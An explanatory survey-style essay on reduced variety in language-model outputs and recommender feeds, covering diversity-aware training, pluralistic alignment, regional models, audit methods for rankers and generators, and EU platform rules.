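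For each prompt, the model writes several answers. A classifier groups those that mean the same thing, and each answer gets a diversity score equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it. The method multiplies this score by a quality score to get the answer's reward. Suppose that two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two each differ from all the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 2/3 of its quality score, while each of the other two jokes receives its full quality score. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a quality score of zero earns no reward, however unusual it is.

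Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's Llama model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Version | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The win rate measures quality as the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one. Training for quality alone improved the smaller model's answers but made them much more repetitive. DARLING improved their quality further and restored their variety. This is good evidence that the usual trade-off between quality and variety comes partly from what developers choose to reward.

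But the judges were other AI models, and *Artificial Hivemind* found that such judges agree less with people on answers that people disagree about. What the classifier counts as a distinct answer also matters. Before DARLING, the larger model answered Amazon all four times it was asked for a single shop to buy a leather wallet. After DARLING, it answered Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. Li and colleagues treat the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but a shopper would probably count them as one. Variety within each model also doesn't guarantee that different companies' models will differ from one another.

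Soft Preference Learning, the method proposed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changes the penalty instead of the reward. The KL term both rewards spread-out output and keeps the model near the reference, and the method gives each of these effects its own weight. In the example with the 60% majority, doubling only the weight on spread would lower the share of answer A from 98% to about 88%. According to the paper, this reduces quality less than raising the temperature to get a similar gain in variety, because it spreads probability over whole answers instead of single tokens.

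A third method, DivPO, teaches the model to prefer the most unusual of the good answers over the most common of the bad ones. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several more.

More variety is not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models vary more than the human texts they are meant to resemble, and that further fine-tuning can correct too much variety or too little. A developer therefore needs a target for how much the output should vary, as well as a reward for variety.

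### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three such targets for questions on which people disagree. Suppose that someone asks whether a city should have more car-free streets, and that 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change. (The example and its invented percentages come from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field.)

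A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers, which here means all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

*Steerable pluralism* means the model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked to. For example, a model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should argue consistently from that priority. Developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow.

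Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as some population does. If that population splits 50%, 30% and 20% among three positions, the model would favour them at those rates over many conversations. This suits a simulated opinion poll better than advice to one person. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone must choose the population, which is hard when a chatbot is used around the world.

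A remedy for repetitive prose may achieve none of the three. For example, ten lively arguments for car-free streets could leave out the views of residents who oppose them. But a model that almost always gives the same answer may accurately represent a population that agrees.

### Movement is not fidelity

A common test of steerability is to tell a model to answer as a member of some group and see whether its answers change. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring whether they get closer to what the group really thinks:

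Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H).

P_H is the distribution of the group's own answers, and P₀ and P_g are the distributions of the model's answers without and with the instruction. D is a measure of distance, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. A positive Δ means the instruction brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

For example, suppose that 60% of a group support a new bus lane and 40% oppose it (the numbers are invented):

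| Instruction to the model | Support | Oppose | Distance to the group | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | – |
| A label naming the group | 95% | 5% | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Real answers from group members | 58% | 42% | 0.02 | +0.08 |

The label moves the output in the right direction but too far, leaving it less accurate than before, because the model exaggerates a modest majority into a stereotype. The real answers move the output much less and make it almost exactly right. Scoring methods by how far they move the output would therefore favor the label, even though it gives less accurate results.

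Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions where groups hardly differ, since a model that shows disagreement there is relying on stereotypes. Averages can also hide errors about groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large one favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two groups still matches the overall 50%. Because the human figures come from surveys, a small Δ for a small group may be noise.

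### Training on disagreement

Standard preference training treats disagreement among raters as noise around one right answer. Other methods preserve that disagreement. Some train the model to predict what share of each group chose each answer, while others learn a separate reward for each group or a mixture of several rewards. This is probably the most expensive remedy within a single model, because it needs judgments from many people and information about those people. It also can't recover opinions that weren't among the raters' options.

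In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to reason step by step and rewarded it whenever it picked the answer most common in a given American demographic group. Its accuracy on survey questions rose from 53.5% to 72.3%. GPT-4.1, a stronger model that was only prompted, scored 66.3%. The gain depends on having labelled answers to similar questions.

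The test also checks only whether the model gives each group's most popular answer. If 51% of a group choose one option and 49% another, a model that always gives the majority answer gets full marks while leaving out nearly half the group.

Prompting alone does worse with online communities. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a profile of a Reddit community and about four possible replies to a post, then asked which reply the community would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Predicting how support was divided among the replies was even harder, and accuracy was lower for smaller communities, which are the most likely to need the help. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

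Work on Overton pluralism is scarcer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views on its own, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

### Who changes the settings

A prompt that makes output more varied works only if someone uses it, and most people have little reason to. A person who asks for a metaphor may get a good one and can't tell that thousands of others received the same metaphor. *Artificial Hivemind* prefers solutions in training partly because they would work without any action by users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most users have little say in how models are designed.

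But providers can change prompts as well as parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that a company can add a better instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation, or reword requests automatically. Everyone would then get the improved prompting by default, and the company could retrain the model later if tests showed that the number of ideas had not grown.

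Defaults need as much care as the remedies themselves. Navneet and colleagues recommend that writing assistants preserve regional expressions unless told otherwise. This would suit an office worker who wants her email to sound like her, but not a colleague who asks for a more professional letter because he wants standard British English for a job application abroad. They also suggest a visible option to keep one's own phrasing, which would serve both workers if people notice it. An assistant that learned each person's preference would spare them the choice, but personalization could leave people with less in common.

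## Using many models instead of a few

A company can retrain its chatbot to give more varied answers and still end up with one much like everybody else's. Another approach is for different people to build more models from different material. Open-weight models make this affordable because a university or ministry can download one and train it further on local texts instead of building one from scratch.

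Extra models offset shared biases only if they learn from different data and from different judgments about which answers are good. They also can't descend from the same earlier model. And people have to use them, or their differences won't affect the culture.

### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models degrade less than one when trained on machine-written text. They took a fixed set of Wikipedia text and either gave all of it to one small model or split it at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies of that model. After training, each model wrote continuations of passages from its own share. The researchers then pooled and shuffled each group's output, divided it equally among the group's models and trained them on it. They ran ten rounds of this process. Every group had the same total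 amount of text, so each model in the group of 16 saw only a sixteenth of it.

The outcome was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a separate set of the original human-written text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

The single model did best at first, because it was trained on the most text, but it soon got much worse. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. To compare the groups over time, Hodel and West averaged each group's perplexity over all rounds so far. By this measure, the single model led for three rounds with OPT models and for two with GPT-2 models. Over all ten rounds, four models did best with both families. When the researchers ran OPT for 20 rounds, the number of models that did best kept rising.

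The proposed explanation is that a model learns little from its own output and repeats its mistakes, while text from a model trained on other passages can restore what it has lost. Consistent with this, adding more similar models did not prevent the decline, and a pair from different families did better than a pair from the same family, which gives some support to the condition that the models come from separate lineages.

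The models had about 125 million parameters, probably thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. With a version of OPT nearly three times larger, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. The benefit of using many models may therefore grow with model size, but this increase in size is tiny compared with the gap to the largest models. In practice, developers also add fresh human writing. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the machine-written text with original text in every round, the gaps between the groups shrank, though the best number of models hardly changed.

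The bigger problem is that the experiment is limited as evidence about culture. Perplexity measures how well a model still predicts old encyclopedia articles, not whether readers would find the group's output more varied or whether the models differ in values. The differences between the models came from splitting English-language Wikipedia text at random, so they don't represent differences between cultures. The spread of perplexity scores also narrowed over the ten rounds in every group, even the one with 16 models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about retraining, a form of blind selection, than about the biases that models already share.

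### Counting models by use and ancestry

The effective number can apply to models as well as genres. In the experiment by Hodel and West, it equaled the number of models because they all wrote equal amounts, but people use some real chatbots far more than others.

Suppose that four chatbots have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of all use. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 1.09, so the effective number of chatbots is exp(1.09), or about 3.0. The four are about as diverse as three equally popular ones. If the two largest run on the same base model, their shares count as one share of 80%, and the effective number drops to about 1.9.

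The next two rows of the table add ten local models, which take 0.1% of use each from the others in proportion (all the shares are invented):

| Models in use | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Four unrelated models | 3.0 |
| The same four, if the two largest share a base | 1.9 |
| Four unrelated models and ten unrelated local ones | 3.2 |
| Two largest share a base, and all ten local models use it too | 1.9 |

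Adding ten new models barely changes the figure if few people use them, and changes it even less if they are derived from the market leader.

Grouping models by ancestry is crude, though, because two companies can train the same base model in quite different directions. The true figure for the first four models therefore lies somewhere between 1.9 and 3.0, but even 3.0 is too high if models with separate lineages learned from the same web pages. Comparing the models' outputs directly would help, and Hodel and West recommend that regulators or researchers monitor how similar the models in use are. Use can be measured by the number of users, which is a reasonable measure of direct influence on people, or by the amount of published text, which is a better guide to what future models will learn from.

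### Regional models against steered global ones

A regional model has to do better than a global model prompted to answer as a local would. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for India, with six models built for Indian users and six global ones.

The researchers first asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and used the answers to place it on a two-dimensional map of national values. With plain prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India on average, but the Indian models only about 6%.

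The second test used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. No model leaned significantly toward the Indian answers under plain prompts, and three of the Indian models leaned significantly toward the American answers. For example, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans considered military rule a "very bad" way to govern their country. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model, gave that answer a probability of 98%.

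Local training sometimes made models worse. Sarvam-M was built by further training a model from the French company Mistral. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with her left hand, the Mistral model answered correctly 61% of the time and Sarvam-M 35%.

To see whether this affects ordinary use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M, some with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and some without AI. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unassisted texts than those written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). When people began to write about a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. Telling it that the user was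 Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions, such as spices that "tell a story", still read like a tourist brochure.

These results are discouraging but not final. The Indian models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and the etiquette test had only 29 Indian questions. Surveys are also weak predictors of what people value in a particular situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected value questionnaires and answers to concrete dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a dilemma only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could match a country's survey results and still give advice that most people there would find odd.

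Yao and colleagues also tested how well models, including regional ones, could stand in for the people of each country. Both global and regional models did better when told to play a local, but they still matched the community less well than a random subset of its members did.

The results for cultural knowledge are better. AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asia. Its technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) presents two new models. The larger one scored higher on culture than the model it was built from in all seven languages tested. Its score rose from 48.8 to 67.9 in Indonesian, and from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 37.7 in Burmese. The smaller model gained in Malay but did worse in Thai and Vietnamese than the newer of the two Nvidia models used for comparison. These tests mostly measure knowledge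 of how cultural things relate to one another, which is different from sharing anyone's values. The comparison also includes no global models from companies other than Nvidia.

Specialization doesn't guarantee knowledge, either. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, a 2026 study of Latin American cultural questions, reports that the Chilean model PatagonIA did no better than mid-sized general models. A model that serves Spanish speakers also won't necessarily know Latin America as well as it knows Spain. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini, tested in Spanish, scored 88.0 on questions about Spain and 81.5 on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America.

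So far there is little evidence that regional models express local values better than steered global ones, and the Indian study suggests the opposite. But most of the regional models tested were local only in their last stages of training, so these results don't rule out that local models could do better.

### What a local model inherits

Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, is Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on a further 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. SEA-LION has been built on different companies' models. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a test of Southeast Asian cultural understanding, lists versions built on Google's Gemma and on Alibaba's Qwen. Version 4.8 uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

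Starting from an existing model greatly reduces the training needed. The first stage of training for the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 took 32 graphics processors less than five days. But further training may not change the existing model's behavior much. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the Gemma-based SEA-LION with Gemma itself on mathematics questions in eight Southeast Asian languages with little digital text. SEA-LION scored 83.8 and Gemma scored 83.6. The questions tested skill, not culture, but the results show how close a regional model can stay to its parent.

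Biases can also carry over through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, including its preferences among equally good answers. In the final stages of training, SEA-LION v4.8 wrote answers and was trained toward the tokens that a Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters would have favoured at each position. AI Singapore also merged the results with ordinary Nemotron models. If Nemotron has American assumptions about what happens at a wedding, these steps could bring them back after the local texts had weakened them. *SEA-LION-v4.8* doesn't measure whether this happened.

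The parent model's design also limits the models built from it. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. That tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao or Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so the same amount of training covers much less text in those languages.

Developing a model separately does not solve the problem if the training data are the same. Sukiennik and Xu (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, tested ten models on the values of 20 countries and found that the models matched US values better than Chinese values, wherever they were developed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the imbalance begins in web text, most of which Western users wrote. Several of the Indian models then learned to follow instructions from English examples machine-translated into Hindi, so even their Hindi training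 data were partly American. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not test it by training a model on different data.

Local writing might help more than translated exercises, but benchmark scores can discourage developers from using it. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) cites a Norwegian study in which adding fiction to the training data lowered a model's benchmark scores but made its writing more varied and readable.

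Collecting different preference judgments is also harder than it seems. If a developer replaced American raters with Indian ones, the new raters might still mostly teach the model to be helpful, because ordinary ratings reveal little about values. Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations of why they preferred one answer to another in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even for the pairs of answers that differed most in values, only 10.4% mentioned agreement with their values. To avoid this problem, Yao and colleagues asked people to rank the values that mattered in a situation and then write the answer they considered right. This takes each person far longer than clicking on the better of two answers.

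### What local grounding can establish

Even if a community supplied its own texts and judgments, a good model would not be enough to keep its culture alive. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) makes this argument about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. It is a conceptual paper that offers eight propositions for others to test and does not evaluate a model.

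Chang describes four places where a system can be locally grounded: the texts it learns from, the model's behaviour, the services people use, and the rules about who may correct the system or reuse its data. Developers can check each of them, for example by testing whether the model keeps to the Hakka dialect a user asks for, whether a speaker can finish a task without switching languages, and whether Hakka speakers have the power to get errors fixed.

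None of this shows that people will speak more Hakka. A well-designed service may attract few users, and Chang does not assume that it can replace parents who speak the language to their children. More Hakka text online would be poor evidence of success if machines wrote most of it. Correct facts don't guarantee cultural fidelity either. Chang cites experiments in which web search improved a model's answers to factual questions about cultures, but did not make it seem more familiar with those cultures and led to more stereotypes.

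A Hakka model could even speed up the loss of variety within Hakka. If it were trained mostly on textbooks in one dialect, learners would get fluent help in that dialect and might come to see the others as mistakes. Still, a shared standard makes teaching easier, and having no Hakka model also has a downside. Chang proposes that speakers who prefer Hakka will switch to a dominant language when AI works better in it.

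### Majorities, propagandists and habit

The Hakka case raises a wider objection, that a national model may cause the same problems for minorities that a global model causes for the nation. Yao and colleagues found that values differed almost as much between demographic groups within a country as between countries (0.306 against 0.354 on the same scale). Their simulated Singaporeans resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more closely than smaller groups such as Eurasians, and adults under 45 more closely than older ones. If a school system adopted such a model, students could find its errors hard to avoid.

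The same study found these gaps in simulations by global models too, so global models are not a neutral alternative. Developers of a national model can at least sample minorities deliberately and publish results for each group, and if the weights are open, a minority can make its own version. This is hardest for the smallest groups, which have the least text and money. They may do better with a well-steered large model if they have the power to correct how it treats their language.

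Open weights also help propagandists. A government or a political movement can download a model, train it to favour its own line and remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the file back. Having more models doesn't stop this, because the driver is goal-directed influence, not a shared bias. Keeping weights closed wouldn't stop propagandists either, since secret instructions like those in the experiment Naaman described don't require access to the weights.

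Openness lets researchers run a published model without the operator's instructions or compare an altered version with the original, but they lose this advantage if a propagandist keeps the altered version on a private server. Open weights therefore make both cultural adaptation and manipulation cheaper, and the balance between them depends on who has the money and the audience to use the models.

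The last objection is that people will keep using the product they know. They may have good reason to, because Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 on the mathematics questions where SEA-LION scored 83.8. A more local model is of little use to someone who needs help with homework in Khmer if it gets more answers wrong.

But people often use whatever model a school, phone or office program provides, so a local model can gain users without persuading each of them to choose it. It could also handle only the tasks where local knowledge matters, such as rewriting a letter or suggesting a story, while a global model does the arithmetic. And a tiny share of worldwide use can be a large share of the use in one language. If a Hakka model wrote a tenth of a percent of the world's AI text but most of the AI text in Hakka, it would barely change the worldwide effective number, but Hakka readers would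 see its habits every day.

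## Auditing recommenders and generators, and adding diversity objectives

A Hakka model may write stories that no other model would, but few people will read them if their apps never show them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations at about 80%. A ranker with that much influence can narrow what people watch even if the catalogue is varied and nobody at the company intends this.

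This kind of blind selection has two main remedies. An audit measures how a ranker or text generator affects variety, and a diversity objective changes what the ranker optimizes.

### How the loop works

The loop begins when a ranker learns from clicks on what it has already shown. Suppose two songs are equally appealing, so 10% of the people who see either one play it. If the app shows one song 900 times and the other 100 times, they get 90 plays and 10 plays. A ranker that counts plays will treat the first song as nine times as popular and show it even more.

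Dividing plays by the number of times each song appeared would correct this mistake, but the estimate for the rarer song would still rest on much less data. A song the app never shows produces no data. In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe this problem on the YouTube Music homepage, where the ranker trains continuously on the last four weeks of its own recommendations and listeners' responses. They tried a correction of this kind, but it made training unstable, so they never tested it on listeners.

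Musicians and video makers can extend the loop by copying what does well, so that next month's uploads resemble last month's hits. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how often it happens. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Chan describes the effect of recommenders on what people produce as understudied.

Later AI models then train on the result. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examines recommenders that use a language model to write the title of the next article a reader might want. The title can seem tailored to the reader when it is a popular one that the model memorized. If a site shows such titles and trains on the clicks, titles that were already popular get new exposure, although the paper did not observe this in a working service. Generative models can benefit from training on one another's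 output, as in Hodel and West's experiment, but *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that they can also become more alike.

None of these studies followed the whole loop from ranker to creators to new models, but an audit can at least measure the parts that are visible today.

### Auditing a recommender

An auditor first has to choose what to count, such as songs, creators, languages, themes or values, because a feed with 50 creators may contain only one language. Ranganathan and colleagues found that spreading recommendations more evenly across release dates reduced the variety of artists by 1.17%, probably because the new rule weakened an existing one that kept artists varied. Values are the hardest to count, since one person may see a comedy as a defence of family tradition and another may see it as a joke about that tradition.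 An audit of values should therefore report how often its coders agreed.

The auditor also has to decide whether to measure variety for each person or for everyone together. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated the feedback loop with Amazon shopping data. Each shopper's purchases became more varied, but the shoppers as a group bought a narrower range of products, which an audit of individual shoppers would have missed.

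The next choice is the baseline. If 5% of an app's songs are in Welsh but only 1% of its recommendations are, the ranker may be under-recommending Welsh songs, or few listeners may want them. Recommendations between friends are often a better baseline than the catalogue. Huang (2025) used posts shared by friends as the baseline in an experiment with more than 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese social media app.

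There are three ways to collect the data:

- *Test accounts* are accounts that a program operates as if it were a user, for example by watching every cooking video to the end. The auditor knows exactly what each account did, but real people behave less predictably.
- *Data donation* means that real users hand over records of what an app showed them. These records are realistic, though people who volunteer may not be typical.
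- *Platform access* can give the auditor complete logs and the chance to run experiments, but the company controls what the auditor sees.

It is best to check one source against another. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which certain test accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with "You commented on similar videos". They also warn that small choices, such as how long a test account stays on the app, can change an audit's conclusions.

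The auditor can find out what the ranker contributes by replacing it, as in the substitution test for blind selection, or by estimating what would have happened under a different ranking. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much Netflix users would watch, and how varied their viewing would be, under alternative algorithms. These estimates depend on predicting how people would respond to lists they never saw.

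*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) suggests that offline predictions can be too optimistic. The team tested two rankings designed to give more varied recommendations on pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people money to spend on books, films, concerts and other activities. Offline, relevance dropped by 24% and 27%, while a score for how much the recommendations differed from a user's past activities rose by 23% and 26%. With real users, the click rate dropped by 37% and 46%, and the score rose by only 12% and 15%. Part of the gap may arise because the offline test estimated relevance from similarity scores and used mostly active users. Still, auditors who can randomly assign real users to different rankings should do so.

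One measurement is not enough, because the ranker keeps learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week. Use of the app stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended, which an audit that ended with the campaign would have missed. Luo and colleagues think the ranker had underestimated how much some viewers liked celebrity content and learned this from their response to the clips.

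The auditor should also report how uncertain the results are. If a hundred test accounts each see 50 videos, treating the 5,000 views as independent observations would make the margin of error far too small, because what an account sees depends on what it watched before. The auditor should show whether the conclusion holds under a different measure of similarity.

### Auditing a generator

Because a text or image generator has no catalogue to compare its choices with, the auditor gives it a fixed set of prompts, collects many answers to each, and compares them with what people produce from the same prompts. Reusing the prompts on a new version of the model shows whether its answers are more or less varied than the old version's. Some prompts should stay secret because a developer could train a model to vary its answers to the published ones.

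A comparison of variety in human and model stories needs the same number of each. Ten stories can't have an effective number of plots above ten, so comparing ten human stories with a thousand from a model would make the people look less varied than they are. It also matters whether the ten human stories come from ten people or from one. If the concern is that millions of users get the same plot, the right comparison is one story each from many people.

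Rios-Sialer repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. If the opening established that the nurse was male, the model wrote more same-sex relationships. When the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes still made the nurse a woman. A single story would not have revealed these patterns. Human writers may also imagine nurses as women, and only a matched human sample can show whether the model does so more often.

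Because system prompts and sampling settings also affect variety, the auditor should test the product that people use as well as the bare model.

### What a diversity objective does to a list

If an audit finds that a ranker narrows what people see, the company can add a diversity objective. A common version, known as maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one item at a time. For every remaining item it calculates

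score = (1 − θ) × predicted relevance + θ × distance from the items already chosen.

Distance means the distance to the most similar item already on the list, and θ (theta) is a number from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the score depends only on relevance, and at θ = 1 only on distance. The program adds the highest-scoring item to the list, then recalculates the scores of the rest. Because the list starts empty, the first item is the most relevant one.

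Suppose a music app can choose from pop ballad A, pop ballad B and a ghazal, with predicted relevance of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The distance between the two ballads is 0.1, and the ghazal is 0.8 from each. The app places ballad A first. For second place, ballad B scores 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1θ = 0.8 − 0.7θ, and the ghazal scores 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.8θ = 0.5 + 0.3θ.

| θ | Score of ballad B | Score of the ghazal | List |
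|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ballad A, ballad B, ghazal |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 | Ballad A, ballad B, ghazal |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Tie for second place |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.62 | Ballad A, ghazal, ballad B |

The list stays the same until θ reaches 0.3, when the ghazal moves up. If the screen shows only two songs, the listener sees the ghazal only after that move. A company that raised θ from 0 to 0.2 could truthfully announce that it had added a diversity objective, although this listener's list would not change.

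The formula also diversifies each person's list separately. If every listener's second song is the same ghazal, each list is more varied, but all the other ghazals remain unheard.

### What happened when platforms added variety

Pinterest, where people save pictures for ideas, found that diversifying its feed lowers engagement at first but raises it later. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed*, by He, He and colleagues who work on the company's recommendations, reports that when Pinterest removed the part of the system that diversifies the feed, users saved more pictures on the first day but fewer than before by the second week. A one-day test would therefore have led to the wrong design. The paper adds that people who see a less diverse feed produce less diverse data, which makes the next feed narrower still.

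*From Features to Transformers* (2025) reports that daily users fell by 0.18% when LinkedIn removed all the diversity rules from its feed.

*WatchLens* (2026) found the opposite on a research platform with 1,000 short videos in five categories. People stayed longer when the page around each video suggested similar videos than when it suggested different ones. The two findings are compatible because *WatchLens* compared session lengths, while Pinterest followed its users for weeks. Everyone in the experiment also had a home feed that drew equally on all five categories, so even people who got similar suggestions saw some variety.

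The test on pass Culture is the clearest case of variety that people saw but did not choose. The ranking that lost the most clicks ignored each user's tastes when choosing among the candidates, yet its diversity score was almost the same as that of the milder new ranking, so ignoring tastes added little diversity. The milder ranking's click rate was still 37% lower than the old ranking's. If 20% of clicks under the old ranking led to an unfamiliar activity, that share would have had to reach about 32% under the milder one to keep the number of such clicks from falling. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report this share, and the test lasted only ten days, so the app may not have broadened anyone's habits.

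People do sometimes engage with what they are shown. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) describes an experiment in six countries in which Pinterest balanced the skin tones in its suggestions. Engagement with the previously under-represented content rose 15%, while overall activity stayed the same. One likely reason is that the suggestions stayed relevant. Someone looking for a hairstyle still got hairstyles, whereas a pass Culture user who wanted manga may have been offered a dance performance.

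The experiments on YouTube Music show that the effect of a change also depends on where in the system it is made. One version of the ranker multiplied the scores of new releases. Listeners saw many more of them for a few days, but didn't click on them enough, and other parts of the system pushed the songs back down. Another version estimated how much of an item's click rate came from its position on the screen and removed that effect from the ranking. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.70%, artist diversity rose by 0.79%, and total homepage engagement did not change detectably. However, engagement with songs and albums less than a week old fell by 3.39%, and famous artists' new releases had been among the items that benefited from the position bias.

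The boost for new music faded, while the effect of the bedtime videos lasted. A plausible explanation is that viewers liked the celebrities, so the ranker learned to show more of them, but listeners ignored the extra songs. If so, a temporary boost can permanently help a neglected kind of content only if people turn out to enjoy it.

Some narrowing may disappear without a diversity objective as rankers improve. In an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared a ranker that included about two months of ordinary improvements with a frozen older version. They measured concentration as the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, which is high when a few hits dominate. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for what people played, and viewing time rose by 0.37%. The researchers propose that a ranker falls back on hits when it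 can't predict what else a person would like, and that a better ranker does so less often.

But the gains went mostly to moderately popular titles. The less popular half of the catalogue barely benefited, because there is too little data on those titles. A film in a minority language is likely to be in that half, so better prediction alone probably won't help it much.

*ConAlign* (2026) reports a similar combination of benefits on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Correcting for bias in the training data made recommendations more varied and raised the number of daily users by 0.069% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), a small gain even at the top of that range.

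The experiments give companies some reason to add variety, as long as they keep the recommendations relevant and wait several weeks before judging the results. But companies ran most of the tests on their own products, and they may be less willing to publish failures. The tests also mostly measured what keeps people using an app. The bedtime campaign did that too, although it was meant to get people off the app.

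### Gaming the target

A company can improve a diversity score without cheating and without changing what people watch or hear. The score on the pass Culture app gives a recommendation 2.5 points if it comes from a category that is new to the user and 2 points for a new type of venue. The score does not depend on where the recommendation appears on the page. After the diversity filter picks 60 activities, the app sorts them by popularity, so an obscure dance performance could earn full points near the bottom of the page.

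Uploaders can cheat, though, if the app measures distance by genre label. Suppose an AI generator made the ghazal in the example and it sounds much like pop, so its real distance from the ballads is only 0.3. At that distance, it would need a θ above 0.6 to get second place. But the app still counts it as 0.8 away because of its label, and gives it second place at any θ above 0.3. Someone uploading generated pop in bulk could label it with whatever genre was rarest.

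One defence is to judge the result by a different measure from the one the ranker optimizes. If the ranker uses genre labels, the auditor can compare how the songs people listened to sound. Counting only songs that people finished or came back to later would also stop a platform from getting credit for recommendations that everyone skipped. This test is stricter than counting every song recommended, but it can be unfair to difficult works that need time to find an audience.

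### What EU law gives auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors some legal support. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that distribute users' content to at least 45 million people a month in the EU, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Netflix is not covered, since its users don't upload the films. Every year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from their recommenders, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that a platform must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds and document how. Under Article 40, approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks.

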